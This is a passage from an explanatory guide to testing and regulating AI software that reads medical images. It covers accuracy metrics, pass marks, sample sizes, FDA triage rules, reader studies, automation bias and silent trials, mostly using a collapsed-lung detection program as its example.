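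These figures depend on what counts as finding a lesion. If any overlap is enough, a box drawn around the whole lung counts as finding every nodule in it. A stricter rule might require the centre of the mark to lie inside the nodule. The FDA asks developers to describe and fix the scoring rule before the study begins. For software that both detects and diagnoses disease, the regulation in the eCFR requires a test of location accuracy if the product shows locations. Even with a good curve, a program that finds 90% of nodules may miss nearly all the small ones.

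### Outlines and sizes

The usual measure for an outline is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 if the outlines match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

Missing a small part of a large object barely lowers the Dice coefficient. Suppose a radiologist outlines an area of liver that covers 10,000 pixels, and the software's outline is identical except that it leaves out a 100-pixel bulge at the edge. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 9,900 / (9,900 + 10,000), or 0.995. If the bulge is a tumour, the software has missed the most important part. The Hausdorff distance would show the error, because it measures the largest gap between the two outlines. But one stray pixel can make that distance large even if the rest of the outline is excellent, so developers often report both.

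When software measures sizes, its average error can be misleading. If it measures the gap around a collapsed lung as 1 cm too wide in half the patients and 1 cm too narrow in the other half, its average error is zero. A Bland-Altman plot would reveal these errors because it shows the difference between the software and the reference measurement for each patient. Readers can see how widely the errors spread and whether they grow with size. A US rule of June 2026 for software that measures images, also in the eCFR, lists all three of these measures as examples of acceptable evidence.

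### Time to notification

Developers of triage software usually report how many seconds the software takes to send a flag, as Qure.ai did, but the time a patient gains depends mostly on the queue of scans waiting to be read.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a paper by FDA researchers, uses the mathematics of queues to estimate the time saved. In its simplest model, one radiologist reads images in order of arrival. With the software, the radiologist interrupts any other reading when a flagged image comes in. The table applies this model to the collapsed-lung program, assuming that 2% of the images show a collapse and that reading an image takes ten minutes on average.

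| Average wait | Radiologist busy 90% of the time | Radiologist busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient, without the software | 90 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Flagged patients | 1.2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| Unflagged patients | 102 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| All patients with a collapsed lung, flagged or not | 11 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

The same program shortens the wait for patients with a collapsed lung by about 79 minutes in the busy department and by less than 4 in the quiet one. Thompson and colleagues likewise found that triage software helps most where radiologists are few and busy. A flag that arrives ten seconds sooner makes almost no difference in either department. The table also shows that, in the busy department, a patient whose collapsed lung the program misses waits 12 minutes longer than without the software.

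The model overestimates the time the software saves because it assumes radiologists turn to a flagged image immediately. Its designers acknowledge that some would first finish the image they were reading. If radiologists ignored the flags altogether, the time to notification would not change.

### Risk scores

Some software gives a probability, such as a 10% risk that a tumour is malignant. Calibration measures how closely those probabilities match actual outcomes. If the software gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, about 100 of them should have malignant tumours.

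A high AUC does not guarantee accurate probabilities, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would be given a risk below 1%, and her surgeon might choose too small an operation.

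Average calibration can hide errors. Suppose the software gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5% and another 1,000 a risk of 15%, but the true risk in both groups is 10%. It predicts 200 cases and 200 occur, so average calibration is perfect even though the predicted risk is wrong for both groups. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which compares predicted and actual risk across the whole range.

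### Confidence intervals

Any test uses a sample of patients, and another sample would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If developers repeated a test many times on new samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

In the test of 100 X-rays, the program flagged 18 of 20 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If it had flagged 180 of 200, its sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would run from 85% to 94%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases.

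The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If the company searched old reports for its cases and so missed the faint collapses, a test on 10,000 such cases would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. The interval can also be too narrow if several X-rays come from the same patient, because they resemble one another and add less information than X-rays from different people. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks developers to correct for this.

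### Three kinds of pass mark

The draft guidance asks developers to set the criteria for success before the study. They should normally judge the main result by the less favorable end of its confidence interval, because the measured value alone does not account for chance.

The simplest pass mark is a performance goal, which is a fixed minimum such as a sensitivity of 80%. The program passes if the whole confidence interval for its result lies above that minimum.

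The other two kinds of pass mark use a comparator, such as an earlier product or a clinician working without the software. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new program is worse than the comparator by no more than a set margin, and a superiority test checks whether it is better. The FDA wants the comparator tested on the same patients, because otherwise one of the two may have had easier cases.

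Suppose the collapsed-lung program and an older program both analyse 200 X-rays that show a collapse. The new program flags 180, including 10 that the old one misses. The old program flags 182, including 12 that the new one misses. The new program's sensitivity is 1 percentage point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.6 points lower to 3.6 points higher.

| Pass mark | What the company must show | Result |
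|---|---|---|
| Performance goal of 80% | Lower end of the sensitivity interval is above 80% | Passes, at 85% |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 10 points | The program is at most 10 points worse | Passes, at 5.6 points worse |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 5 points | The program is at most 5 points worse | Fails, at 5.6 points worse |
| Superiority | The whole interval is above zero | Fails |

The same program tested on the same X-rays therefore passes or fails depending on the margin the company chose beforehand. That margin needs a medical reason. If 200 of every 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a margin of 10 percentage points allows up to 20 more missed patients, and the company should be able to explain why that is tolerable.

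Superiority is the natural test when developers claim that their software improves on existing practice, as they do for software that marks suspicious areas. For triage software, they mostly use performance goals.

### How many cases the company needs

The company expects its program to have a sensitivity of 90% and wants to show that it is above 80%. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing if the true figure is only 80%, which is the usual two-sided 5% level. It also wants an 80% chance of passing if the true figure is 90%, and statisticians call this chance the power of the study. The number of diseased cases it needs is

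n = (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1))² / 0.1² ≈ 108.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much the result for a single case varies when the sensitivity is 80% or 90%, and the 0.1 is the difference between those two sensitivities.

With 108 collapsed lungs, the program must flag at least 95 (88%) to pass. A program with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass only about a quarter of the time, even though that is better than 80%.

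At a prevalence of 2%, the company would need about 5,400 consecutive patients to find 108 collapsed lungs, which is why developers enrich their test sets with positive cases.

The size of the study depends mostly on the gap between the expected result and the pass mark. If the company raised its pass mark from 80% to 85%, it would need 363 cases of collapsed lung instead of 108. A lower pass mark is easier to meet and also allows a much smaller, cheaper study.

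### Small subgroups

The same arithmetic applies to every subgroup. Suppose 11 of the 108 collapsed lungs are from patients over 85, and the program flags 10 of them. Its sensitivity in this group is 91%, slightly better than the overall figure, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 59% to 99.8%, so the program could be missing two in five of these cases.

To prove a sensitivity above 80% separately in each of four age groups, the company would need 108 cases in each, or 432 in all. In its draft, the FDA asks for this only when a developer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise it asks for reasonable numbers, enough for the results to be meaningful. That is a sensible compromise, because few developers could afford full proof for every combination of age, sex and machine. But if a subgroup figure comes from only 11 patients, a hospital should treat performance in that subgroup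 as still unknown, however reassuring the figure is.

### The US rule for triage software

The FDA's special controls for triage software are in section 892.2080 of the federal device regulations. The eCFR gives their current text. The developer must provide:

- a detailed description of the algorithms, including their inputs, outputs and limitations;
- a description of the "pre-specified performance testing protocols and dataset(s)" used to assess whether the device provides effective triage;
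- results that show effective triage, based on "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness", with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts" to give estimates and confidence intervals for each;
- "stand-alone performance testing protocols and results";
- software documentation, such as a hazard analysis and system tests with their pass criteria.

The labelling must report triage effectiveness, the algorithm's accuracy and the statistical uncertainty. The rule sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or time saved.

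The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that created the category, lists the risks behind these requirements. They include delayed care when the software fails to prioritise an image with a positive finding, and delayed reading of other patients' images when it flags one. The company can estimate the first risk from sensitivity, and the second from specificity and queue length.

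The FDA's *Product Classification* database does give a number. Its entry for QFM, the code for software that prioritises images with lesions, describes such products as achieving effective triage through "high sensitivity and specificity >95% AUC". The first version of the collapsed-lung program, with an AUC of 0.92, would fall short. The entry for QAS, another code under the same regulation, is almost identical but has no AUC figure. A database entry does not have the force of a regulation, but developers take the number seriously. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a program from the Israeli company Aidoc that looks for collapsed lungs and three other conditions on CT scans. Its code is QAS, but Aidoc still aimed for the lower end of the AUC interval to exceed 0.95.

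### A recent clearance: CXRDetectAI

On 8 July 2026 the FDA cleared CXRDetectAI, a program from the Texas company NeurocareAI that tags adult chest X-rays as "critical" if it suspects a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Its predicate was Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a program with the same purpose. The FDA's public summary describes a standalone test on 839 archived X-rays, of which 190 showed a collapsed lung according to three radiologists. The results for collapsed lungs were:

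| Measure | Pass mark | CXRDetectAI (95% interval) | Predicate, on its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 80%, including the lower end of the interval | 97.4% (94.0% to 99.1%) | 88.9% |
| Specificity | Above 80%, including the lower end of the interval | 96.8% (95.1% to 98.0%) | 90.5% |
| AUC | Above 0.95 | 0.979 (0.968 to 0.989) | 0.963 |
| Average processing time | None stated | 4.8, 9.2 or 21.5 seconds, depending on the installation | 20.5 seconds |

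NeurocareAI also required an overall accuracy above 80%. That is a very weak test, because 649 of the 839 X-rays showed no collapsed lung, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 77% accurate.

CXRDetectAI did far better than its pass marks, and the overall intervals are narrow. It is less clear that it beats its predicate, because the two companies used different X-rays and some of the gap may come from easier cases. Of the 190 collapsed lungs in NeurocareAI's test, 167 were large (at least 3 cm), and the program flagged 164 of them. It flagged 21 of the 23 small ones, with an interval from 72% to 99%.

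The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, also has to be recalculated for how common the condition is where the software will be used. In the test, 185 of the 206 flags for a collapsed lung were right, or 90%. In an emergency department where 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 38% of the flags right. The share could be lower for very ill patients, because false flags were more common on X-rays that showed medical devices such as tubes and wires. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, the software flagged about one in ten of those showing devices, against about one in thirty overall.

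The summary gives collapsed-lung results for 40 subgroups, some of them very small. One X-ray with a collapsed lung came from the south-eastern United States. The program flagged it, so sensitivity there was 100%, with a confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. Only 17 X-rays came from patients recorded as Black. Seven of these showed a collapsed lung, and the program flagged six of them. The AUC for this group was 0.85, below the pass mark of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.

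NeurocareAI argues that the low figure is a statistical accident, because the interval is very wide and the program detected fluid well in the same 17 patients, whereas a real bias would probably affect both conditions. The interval is indeed wide, but that means the data are also compatible with a program that misses half the collapsed lungs in Black patients. The argument about fluid is weaker, because the same summary reports that X-rays from Fujifilm machines caused many false flags for fluid and none for collapsed lungs. NeurocareAI attributes this difference to the image features involved in each condition, so a weakness can affect one condition but not the other. Testing more X-rays from Black patients would settle the question, and archives of chest X-rays are large enough to supply them.

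The evidence for triage itself is the processing time, as it was for Qure.ai's program. CXRDetectAI tags X-rays but does not reorder the queue, so any gain depends on radiologists choosing to open the tagged X-rays first.

### Who should choose the pass mark?

American developers of triage software mostly propose their own pass marks, and the FDA decides whether to accept the results. The draft guidance asks for a clinical justification, for example from the literature or earlier studies. Developers know their products best, but they save a lot of money by setting low marks. CXRDetectAI would have met its sensitivity mark by flagging 164 of the 190 collapsed lungs, or 86%, which is less than its predicate achieved. Because this route to market rests on equivalence, the predicate's performance on the same X-rays would be a more logical standard than a round number.

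Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums more generally. Requiring at least 90% sensitivity can lead to very different thresholds for acting, depending on the prevalence and the specificity. They would start from the harm each kind of error does. For ADNEX, a common choice is to recommend the larger operation when the risk of cancer is 10% or more. This implies that surgeons will accept up to nine unnecessary large operations for each cancer they treat properly. Clinicians surveyed in several countries gave acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%, so no single pass mark would suit all of them.

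The collapsed-lung company can apply the same reasoning. Suppose a lower threshold would raise sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduce specificity from 90% to 80%. Among 10,000 X-rays, the program would flag 10 more collapsed lungs and 980 more X-rays without one. The change is worthwhile only if reading one collapsed lung sooner justifies moving 98 other patients up the queue unnecessarily. Emergency doctors and patients are better placed to judge this than the company's engineers. Aidoc's program has five settings, so users can choose the balance that suits them. For collapsed lungs, the settings range from 98.5% sensitivity with 89.0% specificity to 88.8% sensitivity with 98.6% specificity.

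Regulators still have good reasons to set a minimum. Without one, each developer could choose assumptions about harms and prevalence that favoured its product, and hospitals would struggle to compare products. It would probably be best for the regulator to publish a minimum for each intended use, with its reasons, after asking the clinicians and patients affected by the errors. The software would then have to meet that minimum on cases not used to develop it.

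The minimum sensitivity has to depend on the intended use, because missing a collapsed lung does much less harm if the program only prioritises patients than if it rules out the condition. In the busy department described above, a triage program with a sensitivity of 80% would still cut the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung from 90 minutes to about 21.

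## How is the software tested with the people who will use it?

Accurate software does not necessarily make the clinicians who use it more accurate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested a program that checks X-rays of small children for a bowel blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The program alone found about 40 of 49 cases. Three radiologists found an average of 24 without the program and 23 when they could see its scores and heat maps. They raised fewer false alarms with the program, which increased their specificity from 77% to 93%, but most of that gain came from one first-year trainee.

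Software that detects collapsed lungs could still fail to help a radiologist find more of them. Suppose 200 X-rays show a collapsed lung. A radiologist working alone finds 170, and the software flags 180, including 22 that she would miss. If she accepted those 22 flags and changed nothing else, she would find 192. But the 22 are faint, which is why she would miss them, and she may dismiss 16 of the flags as skin folds. She may also look less carefully at X-rays without a flag and overlook six collapses she would otherwise have found. She would then find 170 + 6 − 6 = 170, the same number as she finds alone.

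### When regulators require a reader study

The company's triage program affects when a radiologist opens an X-ray but leaves the interpretation to her, so the FDA accepts a standalone test. Suppose the company develops a second version that outlines the suspected air on the image. This version affects what the radiologist sees, so the company needs a reader study to meet the US rule for software that marks suspicious areas. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run such a study. That guidance does not cover software that gives a diagnosis, but developers of those products generally run reader studies too, according to the RAPS textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*.

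Some software interprets images without a clinician. An early example is IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Standalone accuracy is the main evidence for such a product, but the test still has to involve the staff who take the photographs, as Google's experience in Thai clinics showed.

EU device law has no separate rule for each of these types of software. The notified body judges whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, so a developer that claims doctors diagnose more accurately with its product needs evidence on how accurately doctors diagnose when they use it.

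### Running the study

To test its marking version, the company might collect 300 X-rays, 120 of them with a collapsed lung, and recruit 16 readers who resemble the intended users. The readers first practise with the software on other X-rays. In the first session, half of them read X-rays 1 to 150 with the software's marks and X-rays 151 to 300 without, while the other half do the reverse. At least four weeks later, everyone reads all 300 again in a new order, swapping which X-rays have the marks.

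Each reader sees every X-ray once with the software and once without, so her two sets of results can be compared. Practice and tiredness affect both conditions about equally. The gap between the two readings gives readers time to forget individual images. Lee and colleagues waited six months, which is safer but makes it harder to keep the same readers.

In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 18 readers looked for collapsed lungs on 125 X-rays without software and, a month later, with it. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.933, and that of radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) with less than a year's experience rose from 0.607 to 0.837. Everyone worked unaided first, so practice could account for much of the radiologists' small gain, but it is unlikely to explain the radiographers' large one. The software alone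 scored 0.965, higher than any group of readers achieved with its help.

A quicker design has each reader record an answer, look at the software's output and then record a final answer. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, with six doctors reading X-rays of patients lying down. Trainees' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3%. Specialists' sensitivity rose from 65.6% to 68.0%, which could be due to chance, but their specificity improved from 90.9% to 95.6%. This design suits software that a doctor consults after reading the image. It poorly represents the use of software whose marks are on the screen from the start, and a second look might help a little even without software.

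Readers usually give both a confidence rating, from which the company calculates AUC, and a yes-or-no decision, which gives sensitivity and specificity. One measure can improve without the others. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers' AUC rose modestly with the software, but the accuracy of their decisions did not change significantly. Patients are affected by the decisions, so a gain in AUC alone is weak evidence of benefit.

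### Readers are a sample too

The main result is the average difference between each reader's AUC with the marks and without them. Its confidence interval has to account for chance in the choice of both X-rays and readers, because some readers gain a lot from the software and others gain nothing.

Suppose five readers gain 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10, an average of 0.04. Suppose also that the company used so many thousands of X-rays that each of these figures is almost exact. The gains still differ from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.041, so the 95% interval for the average gain among all such readers is

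0.04 ± 2.78 × 0.041 / √5 ≈ 0.04 ± 0.05.

The interval runs from −0.01 to 0.09, so the company has not shown that the software helps radiologists in general. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five readers give only a rough idea of how much radiologists vary. The company could narrow the interval by adding readers but not by adding X-rays. The table assumes the average gain and the spread stay the same.

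| Number of readers | Interval for the average gain in AUC, with unlimited X-rays |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| 5 | −0.01 to 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

The company could get a very narrow interval by treating its five readers as the only ones of interest, but the result would apply only to those five people.

In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) describe a study comparing two kinds of MRI scan for finding a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Five radiologists read scans of 114 patients. The average AUC differed by 0.044 between the two kinds of scan, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.088. A new study would need 170 patients with six readers, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend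 at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general.

### How the study differs from a hospital

In the study by Ho and colleagues, 42% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 2% in the company's emergency departments. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* describes a study with 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them cancers. Including a higher share of positive cases than readers would see in practice, called enrichment, spares them weeks of looking at normal images. But a reader who knows that nearly half the X-rays show a collapsed lung will look harder for one. She will probably also trust the software's marks more than she would in a hospital, where most of them would be false.

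A wrong answer in the study harms nobody, so a reader may be quicker to call a doubtful line a collapsed lung than she would be if her answer led to another scan or a chest drain. She has no queue of waiting patients and no phone calls to answer. She may also concentrate harder than on an ordinary night shift because she knows somebody will score her answers.

These conditions apply with and without the software, so they probably distort the difference in accuracy less than they distort the accuracy figures themselves. They can still bias that difference in either direction. The software would look less useful than it is if readers were unusually careful and so needed less help, and more useful if they had plenty of time to check every false mark.

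The FDA acknowledges that clinical conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. As an alternative, it lists a field test, in which clinicians use the product on their own patients, but it accepts that this may be impractical when the disease is rare.

### Computer-aided mammography from 1998 to 2015

Software results can change a lot outside the laboratory, as they did in mammography, the X-ray examination used to screen for breast cancer. In June 1998 the FDA granted premarket approval to ImageChecker, the first program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies of such programs used selected mammograms and measured how many of the cancers the software marked.

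Experiments with readers also looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. In 31 of these, the woman's cancer was diagnosed only after radiologists had read a screening mammogram as negative. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity on those cases rose from 32% to 42%, but they also recalled more of the women without cancer for further tests, 24% instead of 17%.

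In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with the software. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population.

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first large study of the software in routine use. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 centres in three states. Seven of the centres started using the software during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant about 31 more recalls for every 1,000 women screened, and biopsies rose by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The rate of cancers found was almost the same, at 4.15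 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after.

Others disputed the finding. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a 2008 report on a radiology news site, describes a study in which a single radiologist found more cancers with the software and recalled only slightly more women. The Fenton study also had weaknesses. It covered the first few years of use, when radiologists were still learning, and it used film mammograms, which digital images were replacing. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers, so it could not show whether a radiologist who already worked alone would do better with the software.

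Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) answered several of the objections to the Fenton study in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. They used cancer registries to identify which women developed breast cancer within a year.

| Measure | With the software | Without it |
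|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists also worked at different centres, which may have differed in other ways.

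False marks are a likely explanation for the lack of benefit. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who gets used to dismissing false marks can easily dismiss the true one. Lehman and colleagues also cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them.

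These studies tested older programs, whereas today's software uses different models and may make far fewer false marks. Researchers have also since tested some products in randomised trials. The older results are therefore weak evidence about whether a particular new product works, but they are a good reason not to take a gain in a reader study as proof of a gain in practice. In a 2015 commentary reported by MDedge, a medical news publisher, Fenton argued that broad investment in new technologies should wait until large studies prove their effectiveness in practice. Waiting would have spared American patients and insurers the expense of a technology that cost over $400 million a year. But his team had estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms, and few developers could manage a study of that size before sale.

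In 2020 the FDA moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms from class III to class II, which made it easier to bring to market because developers can now use the 510(k) route. They still have to show that readers improve with the software, but they can do so in a laboratory.

### Testing whether users understand the output

Usability testing checks whether the intended users can operate the product safely and use its output correctly. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks developers to identify which user tasks are critical, meaning they could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. A product with critical tasks needs a formal test with users. Developers of other products can choose their own method, but if they rely on users understanding certain information to keep patients safe, they should show that users understand it.

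The company relies on radiologists knowing that a missing flag is no reassurance. It could sit them in front of a realistic reading queue and watch what they do in situations like these:

| Situation | Correct response | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| An X-ray has no flag | Read it as carefully as any other | Skimming it as probably normal |
| The program has rejected a blurred X-ray | Treat it as not analysed | Taking the lack of a flag as a negative result |
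| The program lost its connection an hour ago | Notice the warning and stop relying on the order of the queue | Assuming that nothing urgent has arrived |
| The patient is 16 | Disregard the program, which is for adults | Relying on the result |

A usability test can be much smaller than a reader study because it is meant to find misunderstandings, not measure accuracy. If one user in ten would take a missing flag as reassurance, a test with 15 users has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 41% for a test with five.

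Explanations of the output also need testing. The FDA warns that badly designed visual explanations can significantly mislead users. The Fujifilm program that Nakamura and colleagues studied detects lung nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and collapsed lungs. It colours the suspicious area but does not label which of the three it has found. A doctor worried about a collapsed lung could mistake a mark on a nodule for a sign of one. The company could fix this by labelling the mark. A warning in the manual would be weaker, and the FDA notes that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

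### Following the software when it is wrong

Users can understand the output and still accept it too easily, a tendency called automation bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing a program's heat map and yes-or-no answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by about as much (13.0 points) when the program was right, but fell by twice as much (9.6 points) when it was wrong.

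If those figures held for a program that is right 90% of the time, the students' accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 13.0 − 0.1 × 9.6 ≈ 10.7 points on average. A reader study would show a clear improvement, even though the students would do worse than on their own in the 10% of examinations the program got wrong.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review notes that the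 researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and does not test a real product.

Over-reliance can also affect treatment when the diagnosis is right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave trainees wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. Even when trainees put a case in the correct diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. The company should therefore ask its readers both whether they see a collapsed lung and what they would do next for each patient.

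The company should also report readers' results separately for the X-rays the software got right and those it got wrong. If the software finds 90% of the 120 collapsed lungs in the study, it misses only 12, which is too few to measure over-reliance well. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, made errors much more common by giving nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false finding by the software. But readers who see that many errors may trust the software less than they would in a hospital. The company could keep the natural error rate in its main study and add a smaller experiment with extra errors, using different readers.

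## How does pre-market testing differ from a full clinical trial?

A pre-market test usually shows whether software gives the right answer, while a full clinical trial shows whether patients do better because of it. In a trial, researchers assign patients, normally at random, to care with or without the software and compare their outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the software.

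The two can coincide. A developer that runs a randomised trial before sale and sends the results to the regulator has made the trial its pre-market test. Most developers of image-reading software do something much smaller:

| | Typical pre-market test of image-reading software | Full clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the product performs as claimed | Show that using the product changes care or health |
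| Comparator | A reference standard, with a pass mark or an earlier product | Similar patients whose care does not involve the product |
| Endpoint | Accuracy, sometimes speed | What happens to patients, such as waiting times, complications or deaths |
| Patients exposed | None, if the cases come from an archive | Everyone in the group that gets the product |
| Size | Usually hundreds of cases | From a few hundred patients to more than 100,000 |
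| Duration | Weeks or months | Often years |
| Oversight | Ethics committees often waive consent for stored cases, and the regulator reviews the results afterwards | An ethics committee approves the plan first, patients normally consent, and the regulator may have to authorise the trial |
| Conclusion it supports | "The program finds 90% of collapsed lungs on X-rays like these" | "Patients with a collapsed lung get treatment sooner in hospitals that use the program" |

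Official names don't always match this distinction. Russia's "clinical tests" of software generally don't affect patients' care, and an EU "clinical investigation" need not include a group without the product. A hospital that reads "clinically tested" in a brochure should ask whether the software affected anyone's care during the study and what the researchers compared it with.

### Silent tests

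A developer can run several kinds of study between a test on stored cases and a randomised trial. The cheapest is a silent test, like the one on the sepsis software, in which clinicians don't see the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review of software for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, puts this stage after tests on archived data from other hospitals and before any clinician sees a prediction.

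Stored cases are easy to collect and to run again, but someone has usually cleaned them. In a silent test, the data arrive as the hospital produces them, with missing ages, wrong labels and unfamiliar file types. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how this affected their own model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, its AUC was 0.90. In a silent test on 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at its operating threshold it classed every kidney as needing surgery.

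The team first suspected that differences between the patients were the cause, because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and more often had the problem in the right kidney. But giving the model each child's age and the affected side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining on both sets, the model reached 0.91 on a third set from a second silent test. Testing on more archived JPEGs would not have exposed the fault.

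A silent test can also confirm earlier results. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested software that examines microscope slides of lung tumours for signs of a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. On 197 new samples over four months at a New York cancer centre, the AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.896 on earlier samples of the same kind. The software produced results in a median of 44 minutes, while the rapid laboratory test took about two days. Campanella and colleagues calculated that the hospital could have skipped 18% to 43% of the rapid tests, depending on the thresholds, with roughly the same accuracy.

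No doctor skipped a test, though, and some might not have trusted the software enough to do so. *High Time for Pathology AI*, another 2026 review, says that silent tests cannot directly show whether software reduces workload or changes clinical decisions. Campanella and colleagues call for a trial in which the predictions guide patients' care.

Hospitals can use silent tests to set up a product that is already on sale. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial chest X-ray program silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in Greater Manchester. The program can report 124 findings, and each hospital has to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. The researchers also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, then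 compared three choices of findings.

| Findings that trigger priority | Known lung cancers prioritised | Share of all new X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Hospitals need the figures in the last column, which a developer's archive cannot supply. If more than a third of X-rays have priority, the priority means little. The middle column is weaker evidence. The cancer group included only patients whose original X-ray report had mentioned an abnormality, so the results don't cover cancers the radiologist missed. The researchers also did not follow the 13,802 new patients to find out who had cancer, but assumed that 1% did. One of the researchers worked for the program's maker.

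The collapsed-lung company could easily do better, because a collapsed lung shows up quickly and the radiologist's report arrives within hours. But a silent test of its program raises an ethical problem. If the program flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed and the output stays hidden, the patient may go home with a dangerous condition. The company could ask a separate radiologist to check every flagged X-ray whose report says "normal", and to call the ward if the flag is right. The test would then be slightly less silent, but any other approach would be hard to defend.

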